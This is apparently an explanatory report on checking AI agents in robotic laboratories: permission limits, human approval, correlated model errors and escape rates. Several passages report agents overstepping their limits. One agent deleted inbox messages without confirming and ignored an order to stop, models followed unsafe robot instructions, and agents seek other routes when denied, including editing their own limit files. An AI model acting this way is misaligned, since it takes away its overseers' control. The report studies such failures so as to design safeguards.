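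A Bradford assay could mislead an agent in the same way. Suppose the agent has to find the serum batch with the most protein, and a channel with carryover always handles batch 3. Batch 3 will appear to have the most protein, so the agent may order more of it and test it again in the same position. The second result will seem to confirm the first. Moving the batches to different positions before the second run would give the agent a chance to discover the mistake, just as swapping the channels did in Google's test.

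More measurements can make an agent's answer worse. In Delley and colleagues' third case, the robot mixed pairs of dyes in unknown proportions, and an agent had to work out each mixture using one 96-well plate and an overhead camera. A separate plate reader provided the correct answers for scoring, which the agent never saw. A score of zero was perfect, and higher scores meant larger errors.

One agent tried to resolve the difficult mixtures by adding small amounts of concentrated dye. The dye overloaded the camera's red channel, and the small volumes were hard to pipette accurately. The agent's error score rose from 247 to 307 over four rounds of experiments. It eventually recognised both problems because its calculations fitted the data poorly, and it recorded safe limits for future runs.

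A later agent received those notes and scored 58 on a new set of mixtures (lower is better). The notes probably helped, but this was only one pair of runs. In another pair, where the agents had to commit to the whole experiment in advance, the agent with notes did slightly worse, scoring 162 compared with 142 for the agent without them.

Notes can also preserve mistakes. If the agent in the carryover case had recorded that channel 8 delivered too little, later agents might have increased its volume in every run. Storing the evidence with each lesson would be safer, including the tests that could have disproved the lesson.

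### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known dispute over results interpreted by software concerns the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix and bake powders to make inorganic materials, then scan each product with X-rays. Crystals scatter X-rays in characteristic patterns, which machine-learning software uses to identify the compounds and estimate how much of each is present.

If the target makes up more than half the product by these estimates, the A-Lab stops working on it. Otherwise, an algorithm proposes a new recipe, based partly on a database of reactions the laboratory has already observed. The algorithm can skip recipes whose outcome it can infer from that database, which sometimes cuts the search by up to 80%. A wrong identification could end a search too early or rule out a recipe that would have worked.

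*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Other chemists questioned whether the compounds were new and whether the X-ray patterns identified them. One critic told *Chemistry World* that "a knowledgeable human" still had to compare the data with databases and the literature to determine what the laboratory had made.

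Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 to an early analysis by a critic named Palgrave. He supplied further data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

By January 2026, *Nature* had corrected the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they meant "novel" as new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because the software's training data had mistakenly included it. They also reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive because the target's pattern was too similar to those of other known compounds. The success rate is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

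The correction supports most of the machine's identifications but not the broader claim of discovery. The original team did the reanalysis, though outside reviewers assessed it. A confirmed success can still be impure, and many of the samples contain prominent by-products. An X-ray pattern alone can't show whether a compound is new, since that depends on what other chemists have already made.

The corrected version has a new title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. However, a summary line in the copy on PubMed Central, a public archive of research papers, still gives the old figures of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. An agent that searches the literature could use the old claim in a new plan.

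## Permission limits and human approval

A permission limit restricts what any command can do, whether or not the command is correct, while the checks described so far try to establish whether a plan, a script or a reading is right. If a laboratory caps each Bradford well at 250 µL, the control software will reject a command to add 2,000 µL of reagent but accept one to add 20 µL, even though the assay needs 200 µL. The limit can't ensure that an experiment is correct, but it can limit the damage from errors without any information about the experiment's purpose.

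The table gives invented limits for the Bradford robot.

| Limit | Setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Move plates, dispense, shake and read, but never heat | A list in the control software |
| Bounds on values | At most 250 µL per well and 500 rpm on the shaker | The device driver |
| Run budget | Three plates a day | A counter in the instrument's queue |
| One user at a time | Only the person or agent holding the reservation can send commands | The instrument's queue |
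| Hardware interlock | The motors lose power when someone opens the enclosure | A switch wired into the power supply |

Of these limits, only the run budget helps much against silent errors. An agent that dilutes the serum incorrectly may stay within every other limit, but it can spoil only three plates before a person has to check the work.

Permission limits also need a rule for missing values. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that rejects any experiment with a missing instrument setting instead of filling in a default. The gate's bounds are levels the equipment can sustain, below its absolute maximum.

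### Keeping the limits out of the agent's reach

An agent can violate a limit that is written only in its instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", with no separate program to enforce the instruction. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirmation and didn't stop when she told it to.

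*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that safeguards must not depend on the model refusing unsafe instructions. It cites tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed such instructions.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents also look for another route when they are denied permission. This is useful if the agent switches to an idle instrument, but dangerous if it edits the file that holds its limits. An agent that can edit the tip setting to clear an error can also edit a volume cap to clear one. The limits should therefore be in a separate program that the agent has no password to change, preferably on another computer. A hardwired interlock is safer still, because it works even if all the software fails.

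### Twelve refusals in one campaign

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (November 2026), Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues gave an agent at the University of Toronto restricted access to an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. The experiment compared six oxidants, each at four amounts, to find which combination made the most of an orange-type dye compound from a simple starting material. People prepared the 28 wells by hand, and the agent submitted samples for measurement and interpreted the results.

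The agent drafted the limits: the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the permitted wells. A researcher approved them once and separately switched on the agent's permission to act. After that, the agent could submit samples without asking, but software checked every request. The agent submitted 13 wells during the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, which lasted almost eight and a half hours.

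The agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Requests | What the refusal did |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not switched on the agent's permission to act | 1 | Stopped an unauthorised injection |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Kept two sessions from competing for it |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Saved injections |
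| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | Stopped a possible runaway loop |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Prevented a second set of limits for the same experiment |
| The queue was full | 1 | Made the agent wait |

Only the first refusal directly enforced a person's decision, and even the injection it blocked would probably have been harmless. The others mostly kept the campaign orderly and saved instrument time, although a second set of limits might have given the agent a second budget. None of the 12 refusals stopped a dangerous or scientifically mistaken experiment. The agent never requested an unapproved method or went over its budget, so the campaign didn't test those two limits.

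Nine of the refusals came from the program that hosts the agent, and three from a separate service on the instrument's computer. The host program also enforces the budget and the list of wells, so a fault in it could remove both limits. Having the instrument's computer also check these limits would be safer.

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign's limits, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the budget from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign record, outside the approval step. The increase made no difference because the campaign used exactly 20 injections, but anyone able to edit the record could raise the limit in the same way.

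Two wells, B2 and C4, produced no usable data. The agent flagged both as probable sample-transfer failures, which no permission check could have detected. The researcher later asked to rerun both wells. The agent resubmitted B2, but the service refused because someone was operating the instrument through the manufacturer's software. The log contains no further injection of C4. The refusal, which came too late to be included in the count of 12, protected another user's work but left B2 without usable data.

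Liu and colleagues call their checks "operational rather than chemical" because the checks control access to the instrument and don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous. Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, so it remains untested.

A budget can also change how an agent searches. In 23 simulated campaigns that replayed the real measurements, Claude Opus 5 usually reached the best well at about its seventh injection when the budget was tight. In the one campaign with enough injections for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at its 21st injection.

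### No chemistry on an uncertified deck

Software can't confirm from a distance that the right liquid is in the right vial. In *La Agente Óptima*, Müller, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore require a signature from someone at the bench. Their agent uses a control program called RoBridge to plan experiments for RoboChem-Flex, a robot that runs light-driven reactions in thin tubing.

The agent proposes a layout of vials, and RoBridge rejects it if a holder doesn't exist or two vials share a position. A technician then logs in on the robot's own computer, corrects the layout until it matches the machine, and signs it. RoBridge won't run any chemistry without that signature, which the agent cannot supply. The technician could still sign without checking the layout, so the rule identifies who is responsible but doesn't guarantee that the layout is right.

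RoBridge also counts faults. It restarts the robot after most unexpected failures, but if the same fault occurs twice in a row, a person must step in. RoBridge stores the count on disk, so restarting the software doesn't erase it. The count resets only when a run succeeds or a person takes responsibility for the deck. RoBridge identifies repeated faults by their type and the device involved. It ignores the wording of the error message, because differences in volumes and times would make each fault look new.

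Over five days, the best yield rose from 30% to 59% in 23 valid experiments. Another run appeared to yield 25% but failed the platform's quality check, so the campaign paused. The operator chose to repeat the run, and the same conditions yielded 48.5%, the best result up to then. Without the pause, the agent would have wrongly learned that these conditions were mediocre.

A second robot measured how far droplets spread on a surface. The agent's script recorded every failed measurement as an angle of 180°, the worst possible value, which steered the search away from the most promising mixtures. Limits on volumes or concentrations would not have caught this mistake, and the operator approving the work in small steps missed it. The agent eventually found it while reviewing the results.

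In a November 2026 study, Bai and colleagues address a different problem, that the version that runs may differ from the version a person approved. Their system designs and sets up its own laboratory equipment. After a person approved the plan for making quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals, the system wrote a script of 236 commands. It tested the script in a simulator and recorded the script's hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents. The robot's gateway would then reject the script if anything in it changed.

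A matching hash guarantees that the file is unchanged, but the file may still contain errors. Other safeguards limit the robot arm's speed and stop it when it meets unexpected force, and a person can halt everything from a separate control. An AI agent generates some of the safety rules by exploring possible accidents in simulation. Someone should review those rules before they take effect, since they may contain the same kinds of mistakes as other model-written text.

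### How often reviewers approve the wrong thing

Human approval, like any other check, misses some errors and raises some false alarms. No laboratory study appears to have measured how often reviewers catch errors planted in a protocol or script before a run. The closest laboratory results come from OpenAI's troubleshooting test, where experts scored low on experiments that had already failed, and from the AutoLabs tests, where an engineer overlooked stirring commands.

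The best measurements of human approval come from office software. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or refuse an agent's requests involving email, documents and purchasing. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, often because of something the agent had done several steps earlier. For example, an agent might copy forbidden data into a harmless-looking file, then ask to send that file to an approved recipient. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval prompt.

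| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

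With an ordinary approval prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. They approved fewer when the prompt gave them more information, which accounted for most of the improvement. Rearranging that information brought a further gain, but this could be due to chance. The further gain disappeared for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 whether or not the information was rearranged. Laboratory errors often involve such chains, as in a serial dilution.

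These volunteers weren't experts, and a biologist checking a familiar assay might do better. But a biologist who expects nearly every request to be fine might look less carefully than someone taking a test in which half the requests are bad.

Setting permission rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. Yan compared three ways of supervising a simulated agent that tried to take seven actions nobody had requested. People who wrote their own standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of these actions than people who approved every action individually. The rule writers had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them later. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

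Approval can also become routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 incident reports about agents and computer files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). The reports show that people switch approval off when there are too many prompts, but incident reports can't establish how often approval fails.

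*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating reviewers, adding deliberate friction, choosing reviewers with the right expertise and tracking how often they accept. The acceptance rate is hard to interpret by itself, because a reviewer who approves everything may have a very good agent or may have stopped reading.

### What a person can judge at each level

A biologist can read a one-page plan for a Bradford assay and notice that it omits the blank, dilutes the serum too little or, as in the albumin example, answers the wrong question. Rule-based checks can't judge whether a plan answers the right question.

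Reading the code is a poor way for a human approver to find errors. A missing `new_tip='always'`, for example, is hard to spot because nothing looks wrong. Reading 236 commands at ten seconds each would take about 40 minutes, and a program can compare them with the protocol more reliably than a person can.

A simulated replay makes movements easy to follow, so a reviewer might notice a plate that still has its seal on, as a researcher did with one of PRISM's protocols. But the animation would look the same whether serum was diluted 300-fold or 3,000-fold.

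Human approval is probably most useful at the plan or structured protocol stage, where one correction prevents many wrong commands. A person should also approve the run at the bench, where they can see whether the deck matches the record. No experiment has directly compared approval at these different stages. For early approval to work, software must also ensure that the code matches the approved protocol and that nobody changes the code afterwards.

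An approval request should also state the consequence of the step. `transfer(10, serum_3, A9)` gives a reviewer almost nothing to judge. A better request, following the approach of Hossain and colleagues, would read: "This puts serum diluted 300-fold into well A9. Expected protein: 120 µg/mL. Strongest standard: 25 µg/mL." Conventional software should calculate those figures from the recorded steps, because an agent that has misunderstood the dilution would describe the step wrongly.

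### A person before every run

Some laboratories want a person to approve every physical run, and PRISM's developers still have a researcher review each protocol. Human review is reasonable because runs use up samples, undetected errors can enter the literature, and a person may notice a problem that no rule covers.

The argument against constant approval is that it removes the speed that justifies an automated laboratory. Reed and colleagues describe an agent that ran 151 experiments on a magnetic-resonance instrument in 20.8 hours, or about one every eight minutes. Someone approving each run would have had to stay with the machine the whole time. Reed and colleagues also regard stopping too early or too often as a common failure of agents. Bai and colleagues consider continuous human inspection impractical at the pace agents work.

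In a catalysis study that Müller and colleagues cite, people spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, while an agent needed about one hour and ran experiments twice as fast. But the agent made silent reasoning errors that only human inspection caught, and a team of experts found a better catalyst than the agent did.

Approval isn't the only source of delay. RoboChem-Flex stood idle for 94 hours of a 128-hour campaign, mainly at night and during a 45-hour stop to prepare hardware. Removing approvals wouldn't have saved the time spent on preparation.

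### Matching approval to the stakes

A compromise is to approve a whole campaign and then ask again only when the stakes rise. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common version. Software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person, sorting them by whether they can be undone and how much harm they could do. An invented version for a protein laboratory might look like this:

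| Request | If it goes wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate a run or read a plate again | Costs a few minutes | Allow |
| Run the approved Bradford script, within the budget | Wastes one cheap plate | Allow and record |
| Change a dilution, a waiting time or a control | May produce a silent error | Ask the researcher |
| Use part of a patient's biopsy | Can't be undone | Ask a named expert to approve the exact script |
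| Raise a temperature limit or edit these rules | Removes a safeguard | Refuse |

A rough calculation shows where the lines should go. Approval is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c

where p is now the chance that the run contains an error, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and L and c are again the loss from a bad run and the cost of a person's time. Suppose 5% of Bradford runs contain an error, with the same three hours lost to a bad run and ten minutes of a person's time as before. If the reviewer catches 45% of errors, as people did with the ordinary prompt in the office study, each review saves about four minutes on average and isn't worth it. For a biopsy that would take 200 hours of work to replace, it saves four and a half hours.

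The calculation also supports reviewing a script once and then freezing it. If the laboratory will run a script on 20 plates, an error would spoil all of them, so one ten-minute review saves an average of 81 minutes. The formula leaves out the losses from refusing good runs, which aren't trivial, since reviewers in the office study refused 8% to 14% of harmless requests.

Graded schemes depend on sorting requests correctly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that screening by risk was the only approach claimed to offer both high security and few interruptions, but that no commercial product used it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that users of commercial agents often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they had little control over.

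A laboratory shouldn't relax its permission rules merely because a researcher has approved the same request many times. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish the work, and suggests showing in each prompt whether the action can be undone. In a laboratory, this can change during the day. Dispensing 10 µL of serum is easy to repeat while the freezer holds another tube, but the same command needs a person's approval when it would use the last tube.

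## Combining checks, and measuring what gets through

No single check catches every error, so laboratories use several in a row. The escape rate, the share of errors that pass every check and reach the instrument, measures how well the checks work together.

### Multiplying the miss rates

Let mᵢ be the share of errors that check i misses. If the checks miss errors independently of one another, the escape rate is

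E = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

In a hypothetical laboratory, 20% of protocols contain an error, and three checks miss 30%, 20% and 10% of errors. The escape rate, meaning the share of errors that all three checks miss, is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.6%. The share of all protocols that are wrong and get through is 20% of that, or 0.12%.

Now suppose that a share v of the errors is invisible to all three checks, and that the miss rates apply only to the rest:

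E = v + (1 − v) × m₁ × m₂ × m₃

With v at 10%, the escape rate is 10.5%, and 2.1% of all protocols are wrong and get through, about 18 times as many. The table follows 1,000 protocols through the checks.

| Stage | Wrong protocols left if the checks are independent | Wrong protocols left if 10% of errors are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 200 | 200 |
| After the first check | 60 | 74 |
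| After the second check | 12 | 31 |
| After the third check | 1.2 | 21 |

A fourth check that misses 10% of visible errors would catch 90% of the escaped errors in the middle column, but only one of the 21 in the last column.

Testing each check separately can hide this problem. In the last column, the three checks miss 37%, 28% and 19% of all errors, including the invisible ones. Multiplying those rates gives an expected escape rate of 2%, a fifth of the true rate. The multiplication works only if each miss rate is measured on the errors that passed the earlier checks. Measured that way, the third check misses 68% of the errors that reach it, because most of them are invisible.

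### Errors that every check misses

Checks often miss the same errors because they rely on the same text. If a researcher means a 3,000-fold dilution but types 300-fold, two validators from different companies can both confirm that the commands match the plan.

A check that receives only a translated version of the plan has even less information. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examines this problem in software, where a language model can write both a program and a formal proof that the program meets a specification. Verification software may accept the proof even if the specification leaves out something the user wanted. Finding that omission requires test cases based on the user's request. In a laboratory, a validator that compares code with the structured protocol also needs the original plan, and preferably the experiment's goal.

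People who work separately from the same text can also make the same mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write a missile-defence program from one specification, and found that the programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

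Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity about how to measure an angle. Clearer writing could fix the ambiguity, but using the wrong circle was a shortcut that the specification didn't call for.

Having several versions still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer within every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group on 419. Voting removes a mistake that only one of the three programs makes, but not one that two of them share.

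### How often models are wrong together

Language models can also make the same mistakes because they learn from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Replacing a validator with a more accurate one should reduce the number of errors, but those that remain may be harder for another model to catch.

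These shared mistakes also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, those less accurate than the marker scored too high, because mistakes they shared with it were marked as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that model judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

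For two checks, the effect depends on the correlation ρ between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent. The share of errors that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two checks that miss 10% and 5% of errors. Together they miss 0.5% if their misses are independent, and 5% if the first check also misses every error the second one misses. The average correlation between the text answers of the models tested in the paper was 0.25. If the checks' misses were correlated that strongly, together they would miss 2.1% of errors, about four times the independent figure.

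Choosing models from different families made little difference, and the accuracy of the individual models mattered more. In one set of tests that used the models' internal activity instead of their answers, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly.

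Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ at 0.39, nine models are worth 2.2, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time.

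Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. Written protocols can be ambiguous too, but it is usually clearer whether a volume is wrong.

With three or more checks, an estimate that accounts for correlations between pairs can still understate how often all the checks fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 language models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on pairs of these models predicted about 2.1%. Some problems were evidently hard for every model, which pairwise comparisons don't fully capture.

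Programs written by language models also tend to fail on the same problems, which limits how much voting among them helps. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell below 30% when the same model wrote all the programs.

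None of these studies used laboratory protocols, so a laboratory can't use their correlations directly to calculate its own escape rate. The correlations do make independence a poor default assumption.

### Seven translators and three validators

In the closest laboratory test, Choi and colleagues varied the translating and validating models in their Korean system. They chose 30 diverse ELISA protocols from 1,000 they had collected online, and experts wrote reference translations.

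Seven models translated the protocols and three validated the translations, for 21 combinations. The validator looked for missing steps, wrong values and steps in the wrong order. If it found a problem, the translator used the feedback to try again, up to three attempts in total. The accuracy score was the share of reference values and commands that the translation reproduced, minus a penalty for invented steps.

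With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the validator, every translator improved. The table gives the accuracy of six of the seven.

| Translator | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | About 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick | About 40% | 70–80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 35–40% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6.9% | About 13% |

Accuracy hardly changed when GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick was the validator. Using a validator from a different developer wasn't enough by itself to improve accuracy, since GPT-5 didn't help the Llama models either. Choi and colleagues conclude that the validator's ability to criticise matters more, and that these two models approved translations too freely.

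That explanation doesn't fit all the results. GPT-5 and Llama still rejected many of the weaker models' translations after three attempts, and Claude ended up approving more of them. GPT-5 and Llama may have detected that something was wrong but given feedback that didn't help the translator fix it.

Passing the validator was also a poor sign of accuracy for the weakest translator, GPT-4.1-nano. Claude eventually approved about 40% of its translations, although average accuracy across all of them was about 13%. The approved translations could have averaged at most about a third, and only if every rejected one had scored zero.

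Nearly all of GPT-5's translations were correct before anyone checked them, so their high pass rate is little evidence of how well the validator works. A laboratory would need to know how many approved translations contained an error to estimate an escape rate, and the study doesn't report that.

Choi and colleagues also had GPT-5 write the device commands directly, without the fixed rules. This was slower and less accurate, mainly because GPT-5 violated constraints on tips and positions or put steps in the wrong order. The comparison somewhat favours the rules, because the reference commands follow the same format, so a different but workable sequence from GPT-5 would lose points. Still, if the structured protocol is right, the rules add almost no errors, so nearly all the remaining mistakes come from the language model's step.

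The team also ran two protocols on the real robot, a simple dispensing task and the Bradford assay. These runs show that the whole chain can work, but they contained no planted errors, so they didn't test the validator.

The Bradford results also needed a check after the run, because a validator that works before the run can't check the calculation that follows it. The reported concentrations were about 11 µg/mL lower than the published standards imply. A line fitted to those standards has an absorbance of 0.46 at zero protein, when it should be close to zero after subtracting the blank. A simple program could have flagged this intercept, although the cause might be a curve that flattens at high concentrations rather than a faulty blank. It could also have flagged samples with readings between those of the second and third standards but reported concentrations below that of the first.

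### The cost of false alarms

Each extra check lets fewer errors through, but it also stops more correct protocols. If check i wrongly stops a share aᵢ of them, and the checks are independent, the share that at least one check stops is

1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)

If three checks each wrongly flag 10% of correct protocols, and their errors are independent, at least one check will flag about 27% of correct protocols. In a hypothetical laboratory where 800 of every 1,000 protocols are correct, people would have to look into about 217 false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that inspecting one false alarm from bug-finding software takes 10 to 20 minutes at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. At that rate, inspecting the laboratory's false alarms would take 36 to 72 hours for every 1,000 protocols.

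Alarms are also more likely to be false later in the chain, because the earlier checks have removed most of the errors. If the checks are independent and people clear the earlier false alarms, only 12 wrong protocols reach the third check, along with all 800 correct ones. It stops 11 of the wrong protocols and 80 of the correct ones, so about seven in eight of its alarms are false.

A less strict check rejects less correct work but also misses more faults. One code checker in *Do Specialist Agents Help Code Verifiers?* (2025) caught 76% of faulty programs but also rejected 50% of correct ones. With a looser setting, it rejected 20% of correct programs but caught only 42% of faulty ones.

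The better setting depends on how common errors are. Suppose a false alarm takes 15 minutes and a wrong run wastes three hours. If 20% of protocols are wrong, the strict setting catches 68 more errors per 1,000 protocols and raises 240 more false alarms. People spend about 53 minutes on false alarms for each extra error caught, which is worthwhile. If only 2% are wrong, they spend almost 11 hours per extra error, far more than the wrong run would have wasted.

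Frequent false alarms also make people slower and less likely to respond. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the "cry wolf" phenomenon. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that prescribers in one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings about drug interactions. Many of those warnings may have been unimportant, but a habit of dismissing them makes it easier to miss a serious one.

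Some people respond to false alarms by turning the alarm off. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* describes a fishing crew off Scotland who disabled their flooding alarm because false alarms kept waking them. Three of them drowned in 2016 when the boat flooded.

If people dismiss a share b of warnings without reading them, a check with miss rate m really misses

m + (1 − m) × b

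of the errors. A check that misses 10% then misses 55% if people ignore half its warnings. In the independent example, this would raise the share of protocols that are wrong and get through from 0.12% to 0.66%.

A laboratory may instead add an exception for a script that keeps setting off the alarm, but such exceptions tend to stay. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied a public collection of cyberattack detection rules, whose maintainers had added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times. The paper estimates that 86.7% of the exceptions were still in force three years later. An expiry date on each exception would force someone to decide whether the laboratory still needs it.

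### Which check can see which error

The table compares eight checks on six invented errors in the Bradford assay. "Partly" means the check can detect only some versions of the error or needs an extra rule or sensor. The entries are judgements, not measured detection rates.

| Check | Plan has a 300-fold dilution, not 3,000-fold | Protocol gives samples 12 µL, not 10 µL | Code uses one tip for all standards | Reservoir is nearly empty | Tip is partly blocked | Analysis uses the wrong intercept | Cost |
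|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | About ten minutes of a researcher's time |
| Structured protocol compared with plan | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Seconds, once someone has written the software |
| Assay rules | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Up to a minute per script |
| Simulation | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Seconds or minutes, after hours of set-up |
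| Permission limits | No | No | No | No | No | No | Almost nothing per run |
| Rehearsal with dye | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | A cheap plate and the machine time for a full run |
| Monitoring during the run | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | A few dollars a plate, or a more expensive robot |
| Controls, including a known protein solution treated as a sample | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | A few wells on every plate |

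Permission limits catch none of these errors, but they still limit the damage from larger mistakes.

Only plan review can detect the wrong dilution, so adding a second model to compare the code with the protocol would do little to catch that error. Automatically comparing the expected protein concentration with the most concentrated standard would help more, because it uses a rough figure for the protein in undiluted serum that the other checks don't.

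### Planting errors to test the whole chain

The most direct way to measure an escape rate is to plant known errors and see which ones get through. Setty and colleagues did this for code and pipetting, and Li and colleagues did it for written plans, where LabCompiler named the right type of fault 66.9% of the time without its memory. Testing a whole chain takes a few more steps:

1. Experts choose a set of protocols and confirm that they are correct. They leave some unchanged to measure false alarms.
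2. For each protocol, a person writes down what every well should contain and how the robot should treat it, before any model translates the plan.
3. The testers plant one error in each of the other protocols, some in the plan, some in the structured protocol and some in the code. They test physical faults, such as a blocked tip, with dye and water.
4. They run the chain and record which check stops each error. They also run every check on every error, even if an earlier one has caught it, to find out which blind spots the checks share.
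5. For each protocol that passes, a program works out from the final commands what every well would receive and compares this with the list from step 2.

In the last step, a repair that clears the error message but changes the experiment still counts as an escape.

The team that built the checks shouldn't choose all the test cases. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 model-written checkers that imposed conditions the task didn't justify. For eight of them, the models' own tests used only solutions that already met those conditions, so the tests passed and missed the flaw. A laboratory can avoid this by taking planted errors from its records of failed runs and by including correct protocols written in unusual ways.

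The table gives invented results for 60 planted errors.

| Where the error enters | Planted | Caught by the next check | Caught later | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | 20 | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| Structured protocol | 20 | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Code | 20 | 17 | 2 | 1 |

Eight of the 60 planted errors (13%) escaped, but the laboratory's real escape rate may differ because the testers chose how many errors to plant at each level. If 60% of its real errors enter in the plan and 20% at each of the other two levels, the estimate rises to 0.6 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.2 × 5% = 20%.

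Small tests also leave much uncertainty. With eight escapes out of 60, the 95% confidence interval for the escape rate runs from about 6% to 25%. For errors in the plan alone, it runs from 12% to 54%. The camera system that Setty and colleagues built caught a missing tip in five out of five runs, but their interval for its detection rate still runs from 57% to 100%.

If none of n planted errors escapes, a useful upper limit for the true escape rate is about 3/n. That gives 15% for 20 errors and 1% for 300. The errors have to differ from one another for this to work, since planting the same wrong volume in 300 protocols mostly tests one error 300 times.

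A laboratory can look for some mistakes that models share even when it doesn't know the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite statements. In a Bradford assay, a pair could be "the robot handles the weakest standard first" and "the robot handles the strongest standard first". If two models accept both statements, both have made a mistake. In their tests of text answers, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It can't detect errors where both models consistently choose the wrong statement.

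Planted errors also can't show how often real ones occur. To estimate that, the laboratory can pick approved protocols at random and have an expert trace each one from the goal to the data. If the expert finds four wrong protocols among 200, about 2% of approved protocols are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 5%. This is slow, but it can uncover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.
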